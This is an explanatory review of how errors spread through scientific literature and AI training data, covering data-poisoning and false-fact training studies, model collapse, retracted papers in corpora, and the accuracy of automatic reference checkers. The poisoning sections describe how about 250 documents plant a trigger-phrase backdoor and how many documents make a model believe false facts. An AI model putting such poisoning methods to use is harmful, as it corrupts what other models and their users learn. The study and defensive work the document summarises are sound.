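"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The journal's pages had two columns, and the digitising process read across them, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. Software that extracts reference lists from PDFs has the same difficulty with columns.

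The phrase reappeared decades later in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This time the cause was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a web archive.

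By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, which had become more frequent in the 2020s. According to Retraction Watch (2025), Springer Nature retracted one of the papers in 2024 over several concerns, including nonstandard phrases. Elsevier defended the phrase, which appeared in a paper on bacterial cellulose, as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

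There is good evidence that models learned the phrase, but weaker evidence that they passed it on to new papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspect papers, suggested that a model picked up the phrase and that fraudsters then copied machine-written text containing it. But the papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3, and most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran. A translation error would explain that pattern better than a model used worldwide. The test also used snippets of papers that the models may have seen in training, so it doesn't show that a model would suggest the phrase to an author describing an experiment.

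### How much false text it takes

Until journalists wrote about "vegetative electron microscopy", nobody had written that the technique did not exist. Most false claims in the literature, however, conflict with other papers, so the amount of false text affects what a model learns.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues. When 0.001% of the training data was medical misinformation, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The researchers used adversarial prompts, designed to draw out bad answers, so the increase in ordinary use could be smaller.

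A larger experiment suggests that the number of bad documents matters more than their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. With 250 malicious documents in the corpus, models of every size produced gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, but 100 documents were not enough to cause this. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's corpus.

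If false scientific claims behaved the same way, a growing corpus would not dilute them. But the comparison is loose, because Souly and colleagues taught the models to respond to a phrase that had no special meaning in ordinary text, whereas a false claim about a drug has to override what the model has learned from other papers.

Experiments with false facts have needed more documents, at least for a strong effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on documents supporting 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of the facts with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The 8% may be mostly mistakes the model would have made anyway. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to treat a false fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible facts needed more.

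The variety of documents also mattered in that study. When the researchers kept the amount of training constant but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, belief in one false fact fell from 80% to 50% on one measure. Papers that repeat a claim in the same sentence may therefore teach a model less than the same number of papers that word it differently.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured how training on both true and false versions of a fact affects a model. They continued training four models on text about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of statements that were false.

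| Share of statements that were false | Cases where the model gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | over 55% |

The models' share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so false text mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones. The setting was extreme because the additional training text contained only statements about these facts.

If these results carry over to scientific papers, models are most likely to learn false claims that many unreliable papers repeat and few genuine papers address. A paper mill could create this situation by reusing one template for an obscure gene. A false paper about a subject with hundreds of sound studies should have much less effect.

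### Repeating a false fact and acting on it

A model that repeats a false fact does not always use it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that gave the wrong capital. The trained models assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

They then tested whether the false fact affected a decision. In a guessing game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule turned its answers into a choice among eight cities. Models trained on the false fact ended up with the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models given the same training with true statements.

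Counting only the planted error understates the damage. One model, Gemma-2-9B, chose the right city 88.1% of the time after training on true claims and 61.7% after training on false ones, a loss of 26.4 points. Choices of the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of those points. The rest came from choices of other wrong cities, which the rule can select when some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one. Later training on the true facts restored the direct answers but not the decisions.

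The same researchers trained models on real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson, but police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related matters and charged 24 over allegedly lighting fires deliberately. After training on the posts, models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the 15 answers were responses to prompts that did not mention arson. The models often repeated the story even when they failed to reproduce the number, so testing only for the number would have missed the effect.

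Both this study and the medical one suggest that general benchmarks detect such damage poorly. In a separate experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, training on false capitals lowered one model's score on a broad knowledge test by 4.39 points, but training on true capitals lowered it by nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Training on text that models wrote

Model collapse is a different problem, because it can occur even if no individual statement is false. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term for the degradation that occurs when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output becomes increasingly uniform and bears little resemblance to the original data.

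The loss of rare content follows from sampling. Suppose that a finding appears in one of every 1,000 papers, and that a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model then writes 1,000 papers, the chance that none of them mentions the finding is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on those papers, it has a 37% chance of never encountering the finding, in which case no later generation can recover it. If the finding survives, it faces a similar risk in each later round.

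Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on genuine text (lower means better prediction), and training on generated data raised it by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, performance declined only slightly.

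The main objection to this experiment is that developers do not throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two policies on small language models. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, error rose with every round. When the output was added to all earlier data, including the original set, error stayed the same or fell. The original set consisted of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether keeping a fixed starting set helps, not whether human text has special value.

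They also explain the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. If the first model's error from limited data is one unit, replacement adds another unit every generation. With accumulation, the original data dilutes each new error, so generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² of a unit, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 units. An intermediate policy discards the original data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time, so generation *i* adds 1/*i* of a unit.

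| Generations | Synthetic data replaces the old data | Larger synthetic datasets, no original data | Synthetic data added to the original (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Later work mostly agrees that collapse depends on how developers use the data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models collapse if synthetic data fully replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. A model in such a network can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if the model supplying that data draws on stable sources.

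Synthetic text can harm a model even when it doesn't cause collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated real and synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "model collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed if its error keeps rising from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues use the term when additional data no longer helps. A model whose error levels off at 1.6 units could therefore have collapsed under the second definition but not the first. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that researchers should state which kind of deterioration they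 mean.

Scientific literature is closer to the accumulation setting than the replacement setting, because journals keep old papers when new ones appear. AI-assisted papers also differ from the text in these experiments, since most authors still supply their own data and edit the wording. Complete collapse is therefore unlikely. A gradual loss of rare findings is more plausible, but the experiments used short stories and Wikipedia text, so they do not show how large that loss would be.

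### Errors that return to the literature

Agents now produce papers as well as read them, and those papers can become evidence for the next agent. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that this will amplify publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results and leave out failures. The argument starts from a measure called the null result gap:

share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful − share that are true or replicate

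In psychology, a large project replicated about 36 of 100 studies. If the literature presents about 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap between reported and replicated success is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all these figures as rough orders of magnitude. A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, which adds to the uncertainty.

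Chauhan then assumes that an AI research system exaggerates positive evidence at three stages: when it retrieves papers, when it writes, and when another model evaluates the result. Multiplying the three effects gives an amplification index:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan assumed these multipliers and did not measure them. The paper calls them "first-order estimates, not direct measurements" and bases them loosely on other research:

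- The retrieval figure of 1.4 draws on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. That study measured what authors and journals did, not what a search engine returns.
- The writing figure of 1.3 draws on tests in which models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of summaries.
- The evaluation figure of 1.2 draws on the habit of model judges of favouring long answers and whichever answer comes first. Neither habit necessarily favours positive results.

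Chauhan points out that smaller multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 would still give an index of 1.52. This is weak support, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't fall below 1 even for an agent that deliberately searches for failed replications. The index also doesn't predict the size of the gap after amplification. Multiplying psychology's gap of 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan states that the result is not a probability.

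The mechanism is plausible. One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a limited resource. A large replication across many labs in 2016 found little support for it. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose the theory as a promising basis for new research, and its own paper would then add to the theory's apparent support. Chauhan does not claim that current systems have done this.

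Researchers could measure amplification by giving the same agent a field's literature with and without the failed replications, and comparing its conclusions in each case with those of human reviewers. Measuring the feedback loop would be harder because they would also have to add the agent's papers to the literature and repeat the process several times.

### What reaches the training corpus

Retracted papers get into training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched peS2o, the scientific part of the open training corpus Dolma, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200 of them. In a checked sample, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. This matters because models seldom know about retractions from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall,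 2026), three models denied more than 80% of real retractions.

A paper's presence in training data does not show that a model learned anything false from it. Of the retracted papers that Gracia's search matched, the notices cited paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22% and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. Others involved plagiarism or duplicate publication, where the findings may be sound. In Gracia's related test on European Union law, a model trained on legal texts with many officially corrected errors did not prefer the erroneous wording more often than the model it was built from. One AI model made almost all the judgements in the study, though Gracia checked them with repeated readings.

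Developers filter scientific text, but mainly for quality and format. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, describe how researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance prepared papers from arXiv:

1. Software keeps the body of each paper, including equations and tables, and removes the reference list, citation markers, appendices, figures and acknowledgements.
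2. Fixed rules exclude papers that are empty, too short or too long, as well as supplements and errata, the notices that correct published papers.
3. The software removes duplicates and any paper that contains a complete question from the benchmarks used later.
4. A small language model scores what is left and removes clearly defective papers, leaving 1.8 million.
5. For a smaller dataset that teaches the model to carry out instructions, stricter rules and a stronger model reduce the total to 356,000. The team then balances the subjects, which leaves 220,000.

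None of these steps checks whether a journal has retracted the paper or whether its data are genuine. A scoring model can detect a garbled or badly organised paper, but fluent writing is now a poor sign of sound research, so a well-written paper from a paper mill could score highly. Excluding errata also removes corrections from which the model could have learned that a published claim was wrong.

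*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English language models, found that quality filters can also unintentionally let more benchmark questions into the training corpus. A model may then score well because it has seen the questions.

The ByteDance team also added model-written text on purpose. A language model wrote a plan for each paper and notes before each section, while the paper's own sections stayed word for word. This expanded the corpus from about 30 billion to 60 billion tokens. Compared with training on the papers alone, training on the expanded corpus improved writing and preserved general reasoning. The result fits the finding that synthetic text does less harm when the original text remains, though the experiment covers only one round of training.

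Gracia proposes attaching correction and retraction notices to documents so that developers can remove or label them. In a test with pairs of legal passages, five models chose the corrected version about 53% of the time when the passages had no labels. When each passage was labeled with its date and as either the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. But these labels were in the prompt and made the answer almost obvious. It is unknown whether labels in a training corpus would work as well.

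### Fabricated references as training data

No study appears to have measured how fabricated references in the literature affect models trained on them. Zhao and colleagues, who estimated that authors added about 147,000 such references in 2025, write that future models will learn today's hallucinations. They support this only by citing an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues on the loss of rare content, which did not involve references.

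The other evidence suggests that a single fabricated reference has little direct effect. Many fabricated references probably appear in only one paper, but in the experiments with false facts, models needed about 100 documents per fact to reach a belief rate of 28%. Many also never reach the model. ByteDance's filter deletes reference lists, and Gracia found a references section in only 3 of 3,001 peS2o papers. A model is more likely to learn a phantom paper with 43 citations that is repeated on many web pages, because web archives such as Common Crawl can include pages that list references.

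Removing reference lists from training papers may also make a model worse at citing correctly from memory, because it sees the details of genuine references less often.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same papers, with the fabricated references removed for one copy, and then ask both for references on the same topics. *Gaperon*'s developers have already built something similar by planting invented facts in their training text so that later studies could examine how models pick up misinformation.

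## How well automatic reference checking works

The best time to catch a fabricated reference is before publication, when authors can still correct it and no database has copied it. Several tools now check bibliographies automatically. A tool's catch rate is the share of bad references that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound references that it flags.

### What a checker does with a bibliography

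Most checkers extract the references from a PDF, split each one into fields, search databases for the cited work, score how closely the results match, and decide whether to flag the reference. An error at any step can make a genuine reference look fabricated.

A checker can lose references when it extracts them from a PDF. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) ran several checkers on bibliographies they had generated. One of them, Hallucinator, returned verdicts on only 1,379 of 2,147 references in PDFs. It handled every reference it received as structured data, so its parser presumably dropped the others.

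Li and colleagues also measured how often software reads each field correctly. A parser based on fixed rules got the authors right in 85.6% of references, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. The best version for titles, which also looked at an image of each entry, got 98.5% right. The remaining 1.5% is almost four times the estimated rate of fabricated references on arXiv in August 2025, 0.39%.

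A reference checker can find only works that are in its databases. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that searches downloaded copies of three collections: ACL papers, arXiv, and the computer science index DBLP. It runs offline because conferences may forbid reviewers to send confidential manuscripts to outside services, and it takes about seven seconds per paper on a recent laptop. But it would probably flag most of Hartmann and Park's bibliography, because the three collections contain few nursing papers. Online databases sometimes refuse automated queries, as DBLP did during the audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, and a tool that treats an unanswered query as "not found" will wrongly flag genuine works as invented.

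Scoring usually compares titles. HalluCiteChecker uses

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

and accepts a match at 0.9 or above. Suppose a language model cites "Night Shifts and Working Memory in Hospital Porters". Changing "Porters" to "Nurses" gives the title of Hartmann and Park's preprint and takes four edits, so the similarity is 1 − 4/51 = 0.92 and the invented work passes. The opposite error is also possible. The journal version of the same study has such a different title that a database holding only that version would not confirm a genuine reference to the preprint.

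Sakai and colleagues match on titles alone because authors' names are often abbreviated or cut short with "et al.". This misses references that attach false authors to a real title. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that combines the similarity scores of all fields into one and uses a threshold to label the reference verified, partial or likely fabricated. But a combined score can hide a serious error. If the title, journal and year match perfectly but every author is false, a simple average of the four is still 0.75.

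Comparing authors separately would expose that error but also creates false alarms. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the cited paper's record. In 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the publisher's metadata was wrong, as in one record that gave "Chesñevar" as "Ches nevar". Another 338 were acceptable variants or committee reports, which people cite in many ways.

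The final decision about whether a reference is fabricated is hard because fabricated references often resemble real ones. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, the software's first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but these included only 5 of the 13 that the author finally judged fabricated. The software counted the other eight as partial matches because their titles were close to those of real works. Two of the 13 carried the arXiv identifier of the real paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them.

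### Five tools on 104 references

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on the references in three documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and found 33 problematic, 26 of them in one document. The problems included wrong titles, authors or venues, broken DOIs, and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Problematic references missed | Sound references accepted (of 71) | Sound references flagged |
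|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 |

RefChecker caught almost all of the problematic references but also flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the two-column style of ACL conferences, which may partly explain the result.

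### What a flag is worth

In this test, 47% of RefChecker's flags were right (32 of 68). In ordinary papers the share would be far lower, because fabricated references are much rarer there than in Badalova and Mayr's documents. For a base rate b, a catch rate c and a false alarm rate f,

share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

With RefChecker's rates and the 0.39% estimated for arXiv, this is

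(0.0039 × 0.97) ÷ (0.0039 × 0.97 + 0.9961 × 0.51) ≈ 0.0074

Only about one flag in 135 would be correct. A bibliography of 40 references would produce about 20 flags, but on average only one such bibliography in six would contain a fabricated reference.

Choosing another tool from the table would not help. The share of flags that are right is 0.9% for Hallucinator, about 0.8% for CheckIfExist and HalluCiteChecker, and 0.4% for HalRef. When bad references are rare, this share is roughly b × c ÷ f, where b is the fraction of references that are bad, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. For a given b, only the ratio of c to f matters. The catch rate can't exceed 100%, so only the false alarm rate has much room to improve. For half of RefChecker's flags to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 51% to about 0.4%.

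The 51% is probably too high for ordinary papers, because Badalova and Mayr chose documents that contained fabricated references, and authors who leave those in may also format their genuine references carelessly. The figure is also based on only 71 sound references, which gives a 95% range of about 39% to 62%, even without accounting for the references coming from only three documents. Some of the tools need additional software, and Badalova and Mayr found that results depended on setting it up correctly.

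Stronger evidence comes from RefChecker's developers, Russinovich and colleagues, who ran it on the proceedings of four conferences. It usually classed fewer than 1% of references as likely fabricated, so even if all those flags were wrong, the false alarm rate would be about 1%. The developers ignored errors in the year or venue and had the software search the web again for anything it could not find. The conference papers also cite mostly well-indexed computer science. With a false alarm rate of 1% and the same catch rate, 28% of flags would be right at arXiv's base rate. The tool would then be useful for choosing which references a person should check, but not for deciding the outcome.

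### Larger tests

Other researchers have tested checkers, usually including one of their own, on thousands of references. *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,356 references from real papers, 467 of them fake or wrong. Li and colleagues made one change at a time to genuine references, such as a different author or year. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) also altered or invented most of its bad references. The last column of the table applies the formula above with a base rate of 0.39%.

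| Test | Checker | Bad references caught | Sound references flagged | Share of flags right at 0.39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Their own system | 95% | 5% | 7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPTZero (commercial) | 72% | 47% | 0.6% |
| Li and colleagues, PDFs | Their own system, CiteTracer | 99.8% | 7% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues, PDFs | GPTZero | 67% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Li and colleagues, PDFs | Hallucinator | 27% | 17% | 0.6% |
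| Kim and colleagues | Their own tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 without search | 91% | 15% | 2% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 0.8% |

The best systems wrongly flag 4% to 7% of sound references, about a tenth of RefChecker's rate in the small test. At arXiv's base rate, more than 90% of their flags would still be wrong. Each of these systems did best in a test that its own developers designed. Kim and colleagues say that they developed their tool alongside the benchmark and that its results are an upper limit.

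The tests also leave out many of the references that cause false alarms in practice. Kim and colleagues kept a genuine paper only if they found its title in at least two databases. Li and colleagues excluded blog posts, code repositories and similar sources, although authors cite them often.

A tool's score can change greatly from one test to another. Hallucinator caught 88% of the problematic references in Badalova and Mayr's test but 27% in Li and colleagues', partly because it checks mainly titles and authors, while many of the planted errors were in other fields. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references that Yuan and colleagues took from bibliographic databases, but it flagged 48% of the 2,889 sound references from real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarm rate instead fell from 94% on the database references to 26% on those from real papers. Yuan and colleagues consider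 their two test sets consistent with each other, but these false alarm rates do not support that.

Kim and colleagues identified some of the causes. When they allowed GPT-5.1 to search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing. Suppose that each database lacks 10% of genuine papers and that the gaps are independent. A rule that flags any miss would flag

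1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

of genuine references, while a rule that requires all three to miss would flag 0.1%. Real gaps overlap, since all three may lack the same thesis, so the improvement would be smaller.

Without search, models often mistake unfamiliar papers for fabricated ones. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of genuine papers in a set mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The rate can also change when the setup stays the same, because companies update the models behind their services. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September, so a conference that measured its checker in spring could have twice as many false alarms by autumn.

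### Why several filters work better than one

Fabricated references are much more common among the references that a first check flags than in the full set, so a second check starts from a higher base rate. In the example above, 0.74% of the references RefChecker flags are fabricated. A second check that catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones would raise that share to 12%, and a third, equally accurate check would raise it to 73%. These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same databases, a genuine report missing from those databases will fail every check.

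The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues worked this way. According to Badalova and Mayr, a language model screened the references that remained after the earlier filters, and people checked a sample of the results. The audit raised about 360 false alarms among 97.1 million checked references, or one in 270,000, a rate far lower than that of any checker in the tables. It had an easier task, though, because it did not have to read references from PDFs.

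Each filter also discards some references that really are fabricated. In the three-step example, 88% of the fabricated references would remain (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95). An audit can accept these losses if it reports its count of fabricated references as a minimum. The losses matter more to a journal that wants to keep fabricated references out.

Kim and colleagues' best system in the table sorts references instead of filtering them repeatedly. Their tool labels each one verified, fabricated or uncertain, and only the uncertain ones go to a language model that can search databases. The language model therefore cannot wrongly flag a reference the tool has already verified.

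### Phantom records and web search

Many checkers run a general web search when the databases return nothing. This finds genuine reports and theses, but a checker that accepts any page containing the title will also accept fabricated works that other papers have cited. If 30% of fabricated references appear on pages the search can find, the checker can catch at most 70% of all fabricated references. Missing the rest doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, so a smaller share of its flags will be correct.

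CiteTracer and the system by Yuan and colleagues both store the references they have verified and search this store first when they check the next paper. If either system accepts a phantom record once, it will accept the same fabricated reference whenever a later paper cites it, without searching elsewhere. Neither team tested for this.

HalluCiteChecker's fixed databases avoid most of this risk, at the cost of flagging more genuine works.

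### Whether the source supports the claim

A reference can pass every check described so far and still not support the sentence that cites it. CITP divides errors in legal citations into five kinds, and a database lookup can detect only two of them: cases that do not exist and case names that do not fit the citation. Detecting a wrong page number, a misquotation or a misrepresented ruling requires the text of the decision, and detecting such errors in citations of papers likewise requires the text of the paper. Yuan and colleagues describe their system as testing whether a source supports a claim, but it bases its verdicts on the title, authors, link and venue, so the accuracy figures above do not measure whether sources support the claims that cite them.

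How well a language model checks references depends largely on whether it can read the cited paper. Rao and colleagues summarise MisCiteBench, a test with 6,350 expert-confirmed miscitations from 254 fields. Models were almost always right when they could read the cited paper, but their accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. Wu and colleagues also found that models misjudged far fewer claims when they received the full papers.

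At the same accuracy, a checker's flags are more likely to be right when it looks for unsupported citations than when it looks for fabricated references, because unsupported citations are much more common. Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time on both supported and unsupported citations. If 16% of citations are unsupported, as one of Jeong's judges found in biomedical agents' answers, 43% of its flags would be right. If it checked for fabricated references with the same accuracy, and 0.39% of references were fabricated, only 1.5% of its flags would be right.

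Checking that a reference exists adds little for agents built to search scholarly databases. Tay checked 100 references from such agents and found that the tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code, not the language model. The remaining errors are small mistakes inherited from the database and real papers cited for claims they do not support.

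Replacing a bad citation is harder than flagging it. Rao and colleagues also describe CiteME, a 2024 benchmark in which the task is to name the work cited in a passage from a paper. Human experts named the right paper for 70% of passages, the leading models at the time for 4% to 18%, and an agent with search tools for 35%. Newer agents probably do better.

### What conferences, arXiv and publishers do

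Organisers who act on fabricated references have mostly used software to select cases and people to decide them. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) checked its submissions automatically, using bibliographic databases and a web search. The organisers report a "significant false positive rate" but give no figure. For example, the system flagged references to genuine papers when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then rechecked all of them, so at least three people reviewed each affected paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without further review, but allowed appeals.

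Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated references from 647 of these rejected submissions (3.3% of the 19,525 that ICLR received). CiteTracer flagged 796 of the 807. This is limited evidence of its accuracy, because the set contains only fabrications that ICLR's own software had already found and no sound references to test for false alarms.

ACL used an automatic system to check the references in the final versions of papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. It could do this because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. After experts had confirmed every flagged reference, the conference rejected more than 100 papers. It later required the authors to resubmit through the normal process.

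arXiv punishes the authors as well as rejecting the paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in May 2026, as The Next Web reports. An author whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a fabricated reference or an instruction left over from the chatbot, receives a one-year ban. According to the statement quoted by FlowingData (2026), arXiv will then accept that author's papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

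CERN Courier (2026) describes a somewhat softer practice, in which an author can ask for reinstatement after the year's suspension. In some cases arXiv then requires peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts this condition after three such submissions. Software identifies suspect papers, and readers can report others. All co-authors who agreed to be listed usually share responsibility, but arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands for one member's unauthorised submission.

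Publishers' rules vary. Denny and colleagues note that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) may retract papers over integrity problems caused by AI, and that some computing education journals and conferences reject submissions with fabricated references. One journal also bars resubmission. Publishers that screen submissions with commercial software, such as Grounded AI's, have not released the software's catch and false alarm rates.

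The rules also lack a common definition of fabrication. Not everyone would call a reference to a real paper with the wrong conference a fabrication. Kim and colleagues found that the definition changes which checker performs best. If flags on real works with wrong details count as false positives, their simple tool beats the two-stage system that leads in the table.

No study appears to have measured whether these rules reduce the number of fabricated references. ICLR and ACL kept several hundred affected papers out of their proceedings, but the authors may have submitted them elsewhere. The largest set of estimates over time, by Zhao and colleagues, stops in August 2025, before arXiv introduced its ban. Extending their method to 2026 and comparing arXiv with a repository that did not change its rules could show whether the ban had an effect.

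Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At about 30 references per paper, the average for arXiv in Zhao and colleagues' data (44.1 million references in 1.47 million papers), that is 1.3 million references in a month. A checker with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 63,000 of them, and checking those by hand at two minutes each would take 2,100 hours. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that finding tools is less difficult than testing and installing them, because they quickly become outdated as AI develops and authors adapt.

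## Retraction notices and other records of a paper's standing

A reference checker can confirm that a paper exists, but not that its journal still considers it reliable. Retraction notices supply that information, and researchers have tested how AI tools handle them more widely than any other part of a paper's provenance. They make a good test because they are public, so a tool that cites a retracted paper without comment has missed or dropped the warning.

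### From the journal to the agent

Suppose the journal retracts Hartmann and Park's article. It publishes a notice on its website and should also report the retraction to Crossref as an update to the article's metadata, but many publishers never do. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, collects them by hand, including those missing from Crossref. Its staff search databases and publishers' sites, follow up readers' reports, and check each entry before adding it to the site's database.

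Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in September 2023. At the time, Crossref held about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch 43,000, or about 50,000 in total after removing overlaps, according to *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), from the science editors' association EASE. Crossref's metadata therefore lacked roughly 36,000 known retractions, or 72%.

Crossref's public data service now includes the Retraction Watch entries, with a field that gives the source of each notice. The same retraction can appear twice, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch updates the data every working day, according to Crossref's documentation page *Retraction Watch*. The data covers corrections and expressions of concern (journals' warnings that a paper may be unreliable) less well than retractions.

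Detail can then be lost when the graphs import the notices. OpenAlex stores retraction as a yes-or-no field. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, examined how the database presents retractions and alerted its staff to a problem. Portenoy (2024), in *Retractions data update*, confirmed for OpenAlex that about 2,300 works marked as retracted had received only corrections or expressions of concern. OpenAlex fixed the error in March 2024, but data downloaded in the preceding three months may still contain it.

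OpenAlex now flags almost all known retractions. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from a list of 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex held 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. The list seems to come from Retraction Watch, which OpenAlex also uses, so the result doesn't show how many retractions both have missed.

Databases disagree about which papers have been retracted. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing* combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science, for a total of 49,924 papers. All four sources listed only 1,593 of these (3%) as retracted, and they disagreed about 10,512 (21%). Presumably, at least one source does not cover the remaining papers. The comparison treats Crossref and Retraction Watch as separate sources, so it probably predates the merging of their data.

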